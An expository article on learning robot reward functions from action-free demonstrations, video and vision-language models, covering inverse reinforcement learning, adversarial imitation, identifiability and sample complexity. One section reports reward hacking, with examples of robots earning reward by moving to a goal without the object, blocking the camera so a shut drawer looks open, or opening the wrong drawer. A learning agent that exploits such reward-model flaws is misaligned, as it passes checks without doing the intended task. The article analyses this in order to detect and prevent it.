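# Learning reward functions from observations, videos and vision-language models

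## Learning a reward when no actions are recorded

A reward function assigns a number to what a learning agent does, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, the reward defines the task because the agent has no other indication of whether it is doing well. Engineers usually write the reward by hand, but this is difficult for many tasks, so researchers have looked for ways to learn it from examples. The classic methods use demonstrations in which every action is recorded. Others use observation-only data, meaning states, images or video without the actions that caused them. Some use no demonstrations, only a sentence that describes the task.

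### Basic terms

Suppose a robot arm is in front of a chest of three drawers and has been instructed to open the middle one. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the angles of the arm's joints and the position of each drawer. The robot rarely has access to the full state. It receives an *observation*, typically a camera image, in which its own arm may hide the handle. An *action* is the command the robot sends to its motors at one moment. *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual forms: a target movement for the gripper, commands to the arm's joints, and an instruction to open or close the gripper. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its actions, and a *rollout* is one execution of the policy from start to finish, here perhaps half a minute of reaching, gripping and pulling.

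The simplest reward for this task is 1 if the middle drawer is open at the end and 0 otherwise. In the standard formulation, which Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Observation*, set out, reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected total

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2\, r(s_2, a_2) + \cdots\big],$$

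where $r$ is the reward, $s_0$ and $a_0$ are the first state and action, $s_1$ and $a_1$ the next, and so on. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes early reward count for more than late reward. The agent tries things, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever led to higher totals.

A reward that arrives only at the end of a task does not show whether a given movement advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier progress, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. A clumsy robot may never open a drawer by chance, in which case its reward is always zero. Researchers are therefore interested in dense rewards, which might rise as the gripper nears the handle and again as the drawer slides.

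In a simulator, a program can compute the *ground-truth reward*, the true measure of success, by reading off how far each drawer has moved, but in a real kitchen somebody has to watch or fit a sensor. A *reward model* is a learned or pretrained model that scores states, images or videos in place of that person. Even when the relevant quantities are available, writing a good reward rule is fiddly. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a busy freeway. A rule that rewards matching the speed of the traffic covers one aspect of a good merge but leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms and balance them against each other.

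### Copying actions and inferring rewards

A robot can learn without a reward if the demonstrator's actions are recorded. Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. The method is simple and often works well, but it is fragile. One wrong prediction can put the robot in a state that the demonstrations do not cover, and its behaviour then drifts further from the expert's. Burnwal and colleagues add that copying actions assumes that the demonstrator and the robot share the same action space and dynamics. For example, a robot with a low speed limit cannot reproduce a fast robot's motions by repeating its commands.

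Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Many later methods relax "optimal" and assume only that people choose better behaviour more often. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability of a demonstration $\xi$ as proportional to $\exp(\beta\, r(\xi))$, where $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. If someone walks around a rug when the shorter path crosses it, that is evidence that stepping on the rug lowers the reward. The learner then trains its own policy on the inferred reward. The inference never has a unique answer, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour equally good and is therefore consistent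 with any demonstration. Every method therefore needs further assumptions.

### Why the actions are missing

Classical inverse reinforcement learning requires demonstrations that record actions as well as states. Collecting them means having a robot perform the task. A person may guide the arm by hand while the robot logs its joint angles as states and its joint torques as actions, or may steer it remotely. Either way, each demonstration requires a robot, an operator and a prepared scene. Video of people doing things is far easier to collect. *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes that video without actions is the most abundant source of experience, while robot actions, the most directly useful supervision, are scarce. GR-2, a robot-control system in the survey by Feng and colleagues, learned from 38 million clips of human video.

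A video of a person opening a drawer contains no log of commands, and it does not record muscle tension or how hard the fingers pull. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* that images alone cannot fully determine the forces and contacts a robot would need to reproduce. For example, a drawer that sticks and one that slides freely may look identical until they move. Software can estimate the hand's path from the images, but it makes errors when an object hides the fingers or the camera moves. Even a perfect record of the person's muscle activity would not give the robot actions it could copy directly, because the robot has no muscles.

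This is one side of the *embodiment gap*, the difference in body and appearance between demonstrator and learner. The gap also affects which strategy makes sense. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A human hand is likely to scoop them all up at once, while a two-fingered gripper may have to carry them over one by one. Both succeed, but they go through quite different sequences of states. Parts of a single task can also differ in how well they transfer. *Imitating What Works* (2026) treats human video as a good source for the motion that follows a grasp, but not for the grasp itself unless the robot has a humanlike hand. For the drawer, the robot would learn the pull from people and learn to grasp the handle some other way.

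The gap between human and robot data varies with pretraining. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that a robot policy trained partly on human videos of egg sorting sorted eggs with 78% accuracy and, on average, placed four more eggs correctly than the base model. This benefit depended on pretraining across many scenes, tasks and robot bodies. With poor pretraining, the model represented human and robot data separately and gained little from the human data.

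Some methods infer the missing actions. For instance, an inverse dynamics model predicts which action leads from one state to the next, and a robot can then learn to imitate the predicted actions by behaviour cloning. Training the model takes a good deal of the robot's own experience, and the resulting policy is fragile in the same ways as other cloned policies. Learning a reward avoids the need to infer actions. The reward specifies which outcomes count, and reinforcement learning finds actions that suit the robot's own body. The robot has to practise, often extensively, in a simulator or on real hardware.

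### Why a reward can carry over

Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy for opening the drawer is specific to a particular arm and chest of drawers, but a reward based on whether the middle drawer is open does not depend on who opened it.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tested this in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learned a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged "ant" running forwards, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy that had learned to imitate the intact ant scored −58.8 in the damaged body and failed to move forwards. A new policy, trained in the damaged body on the learned reward, scored 130.3. The ant turned to face its direction of travel and crawled on its hind legs. The comparison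 favours the reward in one respect, since only the second policy was trained after the injury, but a reward makes such retraining possible and a frozen policy does not. Training on the ground-truth reward scored 315.5, so the learned reward still failed to capture a good part of the task.

Nor does every learned reward transfer. In a maze whose walls the researchers moved after the demonstrations, rewards that scored states and actions together drew the agent along the old route, which was now blocked. Only a reward that depended on the state alone led it to the goal consistently. The explanation lies in the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, the altered reward

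$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, makes the same policy optimal as $r$ does. Demonstrations from one environment cannot tell the two apart. If the learner settles on $\hat r$ and expresses it in terms of actions, the reward has absorbed where each action used to lead, and it misleads once the same action leads elsewhere. Fu and colleagues proved that a reward which gives the right policy under all dynamics has to be a function of the state only.

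That is mildly encouraging for observation-only data, which contains no actions for the reward to depend on. However, the demonstrations in these experiments did include actions, and how much a sequence of states can reveal about the reward by itself is a separate question. Rewards computed from images can also come to depend on the look of the demonstrator's hand, the camera angle or the furniture, none of which indicates whether the drawer is open.

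### Two sources of reward

When nobody has written a reward and no actions are recorded, one source a reward can be learned from is observed behaviour. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as an implicit choice among everything the person could have done. They extend the idea to traces that nobody meant as instruction. For example, shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence of what the household wants, because someone took the trouble to line them up. A common but cruder assumption for video is that later frames of a successful recording are closer to completion than earlier ones. This gives a training signal without human labels, but it also counts time the demonstrator spends standing still as progress.

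The other source is knowledge already in a pretrained model. A *vision-language model* (VLM) is trained on images or video together with text, so it can relate images to descriptions. Given a camera image and the words "the middle drawer is open", it can produce a score *zero-shot*, meaning without training on that task. Some methods measure the similarity between the image and the sentence. Others ask the model whether the robot has completed the task and use the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. Zhang and colleagues regard such scores as a rough prior about meaning, not a calibrated measure of progress, and note that they often need rescaling or thresholds before a robot can learn from them.

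A reward learned from behaviour is least reliable in situations the demonstrations don't cover, whereas a pretrained model's score is least reliable where the model's general understanding is weak. VLMs have a documented weakness in spatial reference, so their scores may be unreliable when an instruction depends on a word like "middle". Many recent reward models combine the two sources by training a VLM further on recordings of robots.

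### False positives and reward hacking

A *false positive* is a high reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the task, such as opening the upper drawer instead of the requested one. A low rate of false positives may be tolerable when the reward is only used to score existing recordings, but a policy trained on that reward can learn to produce the wrongly rewarded behaviour.

*Reward hacking* is gaining reward through flaws in the reward model rather than by doing what its designers intended. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts. It requires no intent to cheat, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a pen in a box. If most of the reward comes from the late stages of the demonstration, the robot can collect some of it by moving to the box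 without the pen.

The problem is general. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy reward, the imperfect stand-in on which an agent trains, is safe from hacking only if it ranks policies the same way as the true reward or, trivially, if one of the two rewards is constant. The theorem shows that an exploit exists among all possible policies, but whether a particular training run finds it is an empirical question.

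It may seem that a reward model which judges recorded videos correctly should at least be safe on similar behaviour. A small calculation with invented numbers shows why it need not be. Suppose an initial policy produces 1,000 rollouts. In 100 of them the drawer opens, and the reward model gives these 0.9. In 850 the robot plainly fails and gets 0.1. In the remaining 50 the drawer stays shut, but the gripper blocks the camera in a way that makes it look open, and the score is 0.85. Every success outscores every failure, so on a test of ranking this reward model is perfect. Now train the policy. A common form of training maximises reward with a penalty for moving far from the initial policy, and in the ideal case it changes the probability of each rollout $\tau$ according to

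$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\lambda},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.2$, successes rise from 10% of rollouts to about 65%. The deceptive failures rise as well, from 5% to about 25%. They did not need to beat the successes, only the plain failures that made up most of what the policy did before. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, observed this pattern in a robot that learned to open the wrong drawer more often even as its success rate went up.

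Training also produces behaviour that the recordings do not contain. Demonstration videos mostly show competent people succeeding, whereas a learning robot fumbles, retries, drops things and reaches states that the reward model has never scored. A model that had only learned to give later frames higher scores would pass any test made up of smooth successes, but in training it would reward a robot for letting time pass. An accurate reward can also be too noisy or too slow to compute for a robot that needs feedback while it moves. Accuracy on recordings is therefore weak evidence that a reward model will work in training. The more direct test is to train a policy against the reward model and then score the policy's behaviour with the ground-truth reward.

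## Matching an expert's sequence of states

A reward model trained only on recordings of an expert has no examples of a beginner's mistakes. Adversarial imitation addresses this by training the reward model on both the expert's recordings and the learner's current behaviour. The learner tries to visit the same states as the expert, equally often, but it can use different actions to do so.

The *visitation distribution* makes that aim precise. For a policy $\pi$,

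$$\rho_\pi(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

adds up how likely the policy is to be in state $s$ at each step, with later steps counting for less. If the true reward depends only on the state, the expected total reward is $\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, r(s)$. Two policies with the same visitation distribution then earn the same total whatever $r$ is, so a learner can equal the expert without anyone knowing the reward. This does assume that expert and learner describe states in the same way, which fails, for example, when the demonstrations show the task from a different viewpoint.

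### From state-action pairs to transitions

Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL, short for generative adversarial imitation learning, in 2016. They designed it for demonstrations that include actions. Its discriminator $D(s,a)$ is a classifier that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert and not from the learner. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, write the joint objective as

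$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_E}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho_\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\rho_E$ is the expert's distribution and the entropy term $H(\pi)$ favours policies that keep some randomness in their choices. Training alternates between two updates. The learner runs its policy, and the discriminator trains to separate the resulting pairs from the expert's. Then a reinforcement learning step shifts the policy towards pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

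For fixed distributions, the optimal discriminator is $D^* = \rho_E/(\rho_E + \rho_\pi)$. If a pair is three times as common in the expert's data as in the learner's, $D^*$ is 0.75. A common reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$ when the discriminator is optimal. In this example, it is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The reward is positive for pairs the learner visits less often than the expert does and negative for pairs it visits more often.

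When the expert's actions are not recorded, the simplest change is to remove the action input and train a discriminator $D(s)$ on single states. This also discards the order of the states. Suppose the state records the positions of the gripper and the drawer but not their velocities. A robot that slowly closes an open drawer passes through the same positions as one that slowly opens a closed drawer, so $D(s)$ cannot distinguish the two.

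GAIfO, which Torabi and colleagues proposed in 2018, gives the discriminator pairs of consecutive states instead:

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\rho_E}[\log D(s,s')] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\rho_\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,s'))].$$

A transition from "open 5 cm" to "open 6 cm" now counts as different from its reverse. The learner must reproduce the effects of the expert's actions but can use different commands to do so.

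### Why AIRL needs the expert's actions

AIRL, the adversarial method with which Fu and colleagues retrained the injured ant, cannot drop the actions so easily. Its discriminator has a prescribed form,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

in which training adjusts only $f$, while $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the learner's own probability of taking action $a$. Substituting this into $\log D - \log(1-D)$ gives $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. The form separates what the learner currently does, $\pi$, from what makes behaviour good, $f$, and this is why $f$ can still serve as a reward after training.

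Training the discriminator requires evaluating $D$ on the expert's data, which in turn requires $\pi(a \mid s)$, the learner's probability of taking the expert's action. This probability can't be computed if nobody recorded the action. Gangwani and Peng point out that making $f$ a function of the state alone does not help, because the other term in the denominator of $D$ still depends on the action.

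An inverse dynamics model could guess the missing actions, but Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*, show that the guess is not well defined in general. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(a \mid s, s') \propto P(s' \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s),$$

so the answer depends on who is acting. If hooking the handle and gripping it both move the drawer by a centimetre, a model trained on a robot that usually hooks will report hooking, even when the expert grips. The problem disappears only when each change of state has a single possible cause.

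Gangwani and Peng's method, I2L, uses the learner's own best trajectories in place of the expert's, because the learner's actions are recorded. It keeps five of these trajectories in a buffer. A separate network scores each new trajectory by how closely its states resemble the expert's, and higher-scoring trajectories replace lower-scoring ones. AIRL then uses the buffer as the expert data. In simulated locomotion with unchanged physics, I2L did not consistently beat GAIL without actions. It scored 3,320 against GAIL's 3,217 on a four-legged ant whose expert scored 4,800, but 5,240 against 5,974 on the Half-Cheetah task. Gangwani and Peng built I2L mainly for cases in which the learner's physics differ from the expert's. When they halved gravity for the ant, GAIL no longer learned to walk from the same demonstrations.

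### A reward that survives training

GAIL and GAIfO produce a policy but no reusable reward. Once the learner matches the expert, $\rho_E/\rho_\pi$ is 1 everywhere, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input and the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ is zero. A new policy trained on that final reward would learn nothing. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) calls such rewards non-stationary and aims to learn a stationary one, a fixed function that can train a new policy from scratch to reproduce the expert's behaviour.

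They give the reward its own network, $r_\theta(s)$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$. For each $\theta$ there is a best policy in the maximum-entropy sense, which balances reward against randomness, and that policy has a state distribution $\rho_\theta$. Learning the reward means choosing $\theta$ to minimise the gap

$$L_f(\theta) = D_f\big(\rho_E(s)\,\|\,\rho_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $D_f$ is an $f$-divergence, a family of measures of the difference between two distributions that includes the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. The difficulty is that $\theta$ affects the gap only indirectly, through the policy that the reward produces. Ni and colleagues' main theorem gives the exact gradient:

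$$\nabla_\theta L_f = \frac{1}{\alpha T}\, \mathrm{cov}_\tau\big(W(\tau),\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau)\big), \quad\text{where}\quad W(\tau) = \sum_{s \in \tau} h_f(u_s).$$

The covariance is taken over the learner's trajectories. $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$ of length $T$, $\alpha$ is the weight on randomness, $u_s$ is the ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$ in state $s$, and $h_f(u) = f(u) - u f'(u)$. For the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, $h_f(u)$ is $-u$. A gradient descent step then raises the reward of trajectories that pass through states the expert visits more often than the learner does.

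In each round, f-IRL trains a policy on the current reward and collects its trajectories. It then trains a discriminator $D$ to separate the expert's states from the learner's, and uses $D/(1-D)$ to estimate $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$. Finally, it puts this estimate into the formula and takes one gradient step on $\theta$. f-IRL still uses a discriminator, but only to estimate the ratio. When the distributions match, the ratio is constant, so its covariance with anything is zero and the reward stops changing without becoming flat.

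The method can also run without demonstrations if someone specifies the desired distribution, for instance a Gaussian centred on a goal. When states are high-dimensional, the learner's trajectories early in training are so far from the expert's that the exact gradient carries little information. Ni and colleagues therefore mix expert trajectories into the calculation, which biases the gradient until the two distributions match.

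The f-IRL paper tested its method on simulated locomotion with 1, 4 or 16 expert trajectories. f-IRL beat the other methods on most tasks, most clearly on the ant, while the paper's version of AIRL performed poorly even after extensive tuning. The paper also trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards and scored them with the ground-truth reward, which is the right test for a reward meant for reuse. The learned rewards helped on tasks where a robot rarely succeeds by chance, and they transferred behaviour to changed dynamics.

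Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, object that f-IRL comes with no proof that it converges and handles only rewards that depend on the state. Their own algorithm alternates single steps of policy and reward improvement and provably gets within $\epsilon$ of a stationary point in on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ steps. They present it for demonstrations with actions. With a state-only reward, however, its gradient is

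$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r_\theta(s_t)\Big],$$

which contains no expert actions. The guarantee concerns the optimisation. A stationary point need not be the expert's true reward.

### Matching without a discriminator

Adversarial training is temperamental, since the policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, remove the discriminator altogether. They describe each state by a list of numbers $\phi(s)$, its features, and compute how much of each feature a policy accumulates:

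$$\psi_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

These totals are the policy's *successor features*. The expert's totals, $\psi_E$, come from adding up the features of the demonstrated states. Now consider only rewards that are weighted sums of the features, with a limit on the size of the weights. The reward that best separates expert from learner, which a discriminator would have to search for, has a closed form:

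$$r(s) \propto \phi(s)^\top (\psi_E - \psi_\pi).$$

In an invented example with two features, "gripper at the handle" and "drawer open", the expert's totals are 10 and 60 and the learner's are 30 and 5. Subtracting the learner's totals from the expert's gives weights of −20 and 55, so the learner loses reward for staying at the handle and gains it for an open drawer. The weights change as the learner's behaviour changes.

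In practice the algorithm learns $\phi$ alongside the policy. The features that worked best came from training a network to predict the next state from the current features and the learner's own action. Jain and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated control tasks, with one demonstration per task, a million steps of practice and ten random seeds. Its average score, normalised by the expert's, was 16% higher than its competitors'. It beat behaviour cloning and IQ-Learn, another method that avoids adversarial training, even though both also used the expert's actions. When they swapped in a weaker reinforcement learning algorithm, successor feature matching did almost as well as before, but the adversarial methods did considerably worse.

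Among those adversarial methods, GAIfO scored higher than a variant whose discriminator took single states as input, which supports using $D(s,s')$. The researchers implemented both themselves, so the size of the method's advantage over them is less certain than its robustness to a weaker algorithm. The tasks also supplied clean state vectors, not video. Because the weights shrink to zero as the learner matches the expert, the method, like GAIfO, produces a policy but no reusable reward.

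### What behaviour leaves undetermined

A stationary reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour may still not be the expert's reward. One reason is *potential shaping*, which caused the failures in Fu and colleagues' altered maze. It changes $r$ to $r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is called the potential. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let the potential be 5 when the gripper is at the handle and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at the handle adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ to the reward. Leaving on the next step subtracts 5, which discounting reduces to 4.5, so the total is zero. Each extra step at the handle subtracts 0.5 before discounting, and the total is still zero. Reading $r'$ as the expert's preferences would therefore wrongly suggest that the expert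 values reaching the handle.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom remains. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness with weight $\lambda$, an idealisation of how people choose, and that the observer knows both the expert's policy and the transition probabilities. Then for any function $v$ of the state, the reward

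$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

explains the policy perfectly, and every reward that explains it has this form. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one value $v(s)$ per state.

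The underlying trouble is that a choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of what comes later. Someone who always walks to the kitchen through the garden may like the garden or may only want the kitchen. An impatient person with the same tastes would help to settle it, since that person puts less weight on the kitchen. Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem. If two agents share a reward but differ in discount factor or in environment, and the two problems differ enough, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. "Enough" has a precise meaning. The equation

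$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde P(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

where the tildes mark the second agent's problem, must have no solutions except those in which $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Merely changing the discount factor is therefore no guarantee. Actions also have to lead to sufficiently varied outcomes, and if the equations are close to degenerate, small errors in estimating the policies become large errors in the reward.

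Requiring the reward to depend only on the state removes much of the ambiguity, even with a single expert. A shaping term usually depends on the action, through the next state, so a state-only reward cannot include it. The exception is a potential whose expected value at the next state is the same for all actions, whatever the current state. For example, a warehouse robot might always move from a dock to a shelf and from a shelf to a dock, choosing only which one. Adding $c$ to the reward at every dock and subtracting $c/\gamma$ at every shelf does not change its optimal behaviour. An observer could therefore learn which shelf the robot prefers, but not whether it prefers shelves to docks. If the robot could also wait at a dock, its choice between waiting and leaving would reveal that preference.

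Cao and colleagues give a general condition that rules out such cases. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them. When transitions are deterministic, or when the actions in each state are as varied as its possible outcomes, a state-only reward is determined up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. The warehouse fails this condition because docks link only to docks and shelves only to shelves. The condition also limits Ni and colleagues' claim that f-IRL recovers a state-only ground-truth reward up to a constant, since no algorithm can do so when chains of links don't connect all the states.

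For some policies, no state-only reward exists. For example, an expert who opens the drawer slowly to save effort cares about actions as well as states. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) note in *MobILE* that if two sequences of actions produce the same states, a learner cannot tell from observation alone which one the expert prefers.

### An expert who ends in B or C

Cao and colleagues' theorems assume that the policy and the transition probabilities are known. A record of states gives neither, only the mixture $\sum_a P(s' \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, which is how often state $s'$ follows state $s$ across all actions.

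Suppose an expert starts in the same state many times and ends in state B 80% of the time and in state C 20% of the time. It seems obvious that the expert prefers B. If the expert had two actions, one reaching B with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, that is correct. Every attempt must have used the 0.8 action, and choosing it is best only if

$$0.8\,r_B + 0.2\,r_C \ge 0.2\,r_B + 0.8\,r_C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r_B \ge r_C.$$

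Now suppose that the actions reached B with probability 0.8 or 0.95. The data again imply that the expert always took the 0.8 action, but this time the expert turned down a better chance of B:

$$0.8\,r_B + 0.2\,r_C \ge 0.95\,r_B + 0.05\,r_C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad r_C \ge r_B.$$

Unless the expert is indifferent, it wants C and chose the action most likely to reach it, which had a 20% chance of doing so. The recorded states are identical in the two cases. More recordings would not help, because they would only make the 80% estimate more precise. To tell the cases apart, the observer has to know what else the expert could have done.

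Methods such as f-IRL get this information by having the learner try the actions itself. Suppose the learner starts by choosing its two actions equally often. If one action reaches B with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, the learner ends in B half the time. The ratio $\rho_E/\rho_\theta$ is then $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ for B and $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$ for C, so the update raises the reward of B relative to C. If the probabilities are instead 0.8 and 0.95, the learner ends in B 87.5% of the time. The ratio is then about 0.91 for B and 1.6 for C, so the update raises the reward of C relative to B. The learner reaches the right conclusion in both cases because it has tried the alternatives to the expert's action.

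This works only if the learner has the same options as the expert. Suppose the expert wanted C but could choose only between a 0.8 and a 0.95 chance of B, while the learner can choose between a 0.8 and a 0.2 chance. The learner will infer a preference for B and reproduce the 80:20 split exactly, so it will reach C 20% of the time when it could have reached it 80% of the time. I2L is designed for mismatched physics, but it would not correct this error because it also selects trajectories by how closely their states resemble the expert's. Some mismatch of this kind is hard to avoid when a robot learns from a human demonstrator.

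How much the ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose keeping every reward that fits the evidence and choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across them. If the task is to imitate the expert in the same environment, copying the expert's policy is safe under every candidate reward. But if a robot in a new environment can reliably reach either B or C, and one is worth 1 and the other 0 but the evidence doesn't show which, choosing B risks a loss of 1. Choosing each with equal probability limits the expected loss to 0.5, the lowest limit any choice can guarantee. Lazzati and Metelli treat this worst-case loss as a measure of how uninformative the evidence is for the intended use. A large value is a reason to collect more evidence before using the reward.

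### How much practice the missing actions cost

A learner may need a great deal of practice even when its environment is the same as the expert's. Sun and colleagues gave the first guarantee that the amount stays manageable when the number of possible observations is enormous, as with images. Their algorithm, FAIL, learns a separate policy for each time step. It first finds a policy for step 1 that makes the learner's observations at step 2 resemble the expert's, then fixes that policy and moves on to the next step. At each step, FAIL compares the learner with the expert using a set $\mathcal{F}$ of discriminators, and minimises the largest difference in average output that any discriminator shows between the two.

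For a task of $H$ steps with $K$ actions, FAIL finds with high probability a policy that falls short of the expert by at most

$$H^2\epsilon + H^2\epsilon_{\text{be}}, \quad\text{using about}\quad \frac{HK}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi|\,|\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}$$

trajectories, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and discriminators and $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of distinct observations does not appear. The proof assumes that the candidates include the expert's policy and its value function. The term $\epsilon_{\text{be}}$, the inherent Bellman error, measures whether the discriminators at one step can express the differences that will matter at the next. More practice does not reduce it.

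A richer set of discriminators can reduce that error, but an unrestricted set makes learning impossible when there are so many possible images that no two recordings ever share one. An unrestricted discriminator can then separate any two datasets by memorising them, even if both came from the same policy. Sun and colleagues proved that it cannot distinguish a perfect imitator from a bad one in this case. The discriminator has to be restricted enough to treat similar images alike.

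On two reaching tasks where only the final position counted, FAIL did much better than a version of GAIL that doesn't use actions. GAIL compares averages over the whole trajectory and so loses the order of events, while FAIL matches each step separately. On a longer swimming task, GAIL was sometimes better, probably because FAIL has to learn a new policy for every step.

Sun and colleagues also compared observation-only imitation with learning without a demonstration. They constructed tasks with two actions and $2^H - 1$ states in which any reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number of attempts that grows like $2^H$. Such a task is like a path that forks at every step, with the reward at the end of a single branch. A recording of the expert's states shows which branch to take at each fork, so the learner only has to try the actions to find the one that leads there, and the number of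 attempts falls to the order of $H$.

Kidambi and colleagues proved a gap in the other direction, between recordings with and without actions. They used a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the learner starts from a fixed state and can take any of $K$ actions. Action $i$ leads to a state that is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance 1. Higher numbers are better, and the expert always takes the action with the highest mean.

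A learner with infinitely many recordings of the expert's states can work out the best mean exactly, say 0.5, but not which action produces it. Kidambi and colleagues showed that knowing the best mean in advance does not improve the worst case, in which the learner's total shortfall after $n$ rounds is still at least on the order of $\sqrt{Kn}$. To bring the average shortfall per round below $\epsilon$, the learner needs about $K/\epsilon^2$ rounds. In the hard cases behind the proof, one action has the high mean and all the others have mean zero, so trying one action gives no information about the rest. The learner has to try each action more than once because the outcomes are noisy.

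If the actions were recorded, a single demonstration would reveal the right one. More generally, for problems with a finite number of states and $K$ actions, the error of behaviour cloning grows only with $\sqrt{\ln K}$, so the number of demonstrations it needs grows with $\ln K$. Going from a thousand actions to a million therefore only doubles the number of demonstrations needed. Without recorded actions, the same increase multiplies the practice needed by a thousand. This exponential gap concerns the number of actions, not the length of the task. It also compares different resources, since behaviour cloning needs demonstrations but no practice.

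The construction is more difficult than most robot tasks because its actions are unrelated. A robot that pulls a handle slightly harder usually gets a slightly different result, so each attempt helps predict the results of similar actions. When the dynamics are regular in this way, Kidambi and colleagues' upper bound depends on the number of features needed to describe them rather than the number of actions.

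Their algorithm, MobILE, makes practice more efficient by exploring where it is uncertain. It learns a model that predicts the next state, and relaxes the demand to match the expert wherever those predictions are uncertain. On five simulated control tasks, MobILE outperformed GAIfO and matched behaviour cloning and GAIL, which were also given the expert's actions. Without this exploration, it learned more slowly or failed to reach the expert's level. On a pole-balancing task with random dynamics, behaviour cloning failed, but MobILE solved the task from states alone.

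## Imitating a demonstrator seen from another viewpoint

Matching an expert's sequence of states works only if the expert's and learner's states are represented in the same way. With video, moving the camera is enough to break this condition. Suppose a phone to the left of a chest of drawers films a person opening the middle drawer, while the robot's camera is on the right. No frame from one camera will match a frame from the other, even when the drawer is open equally far.

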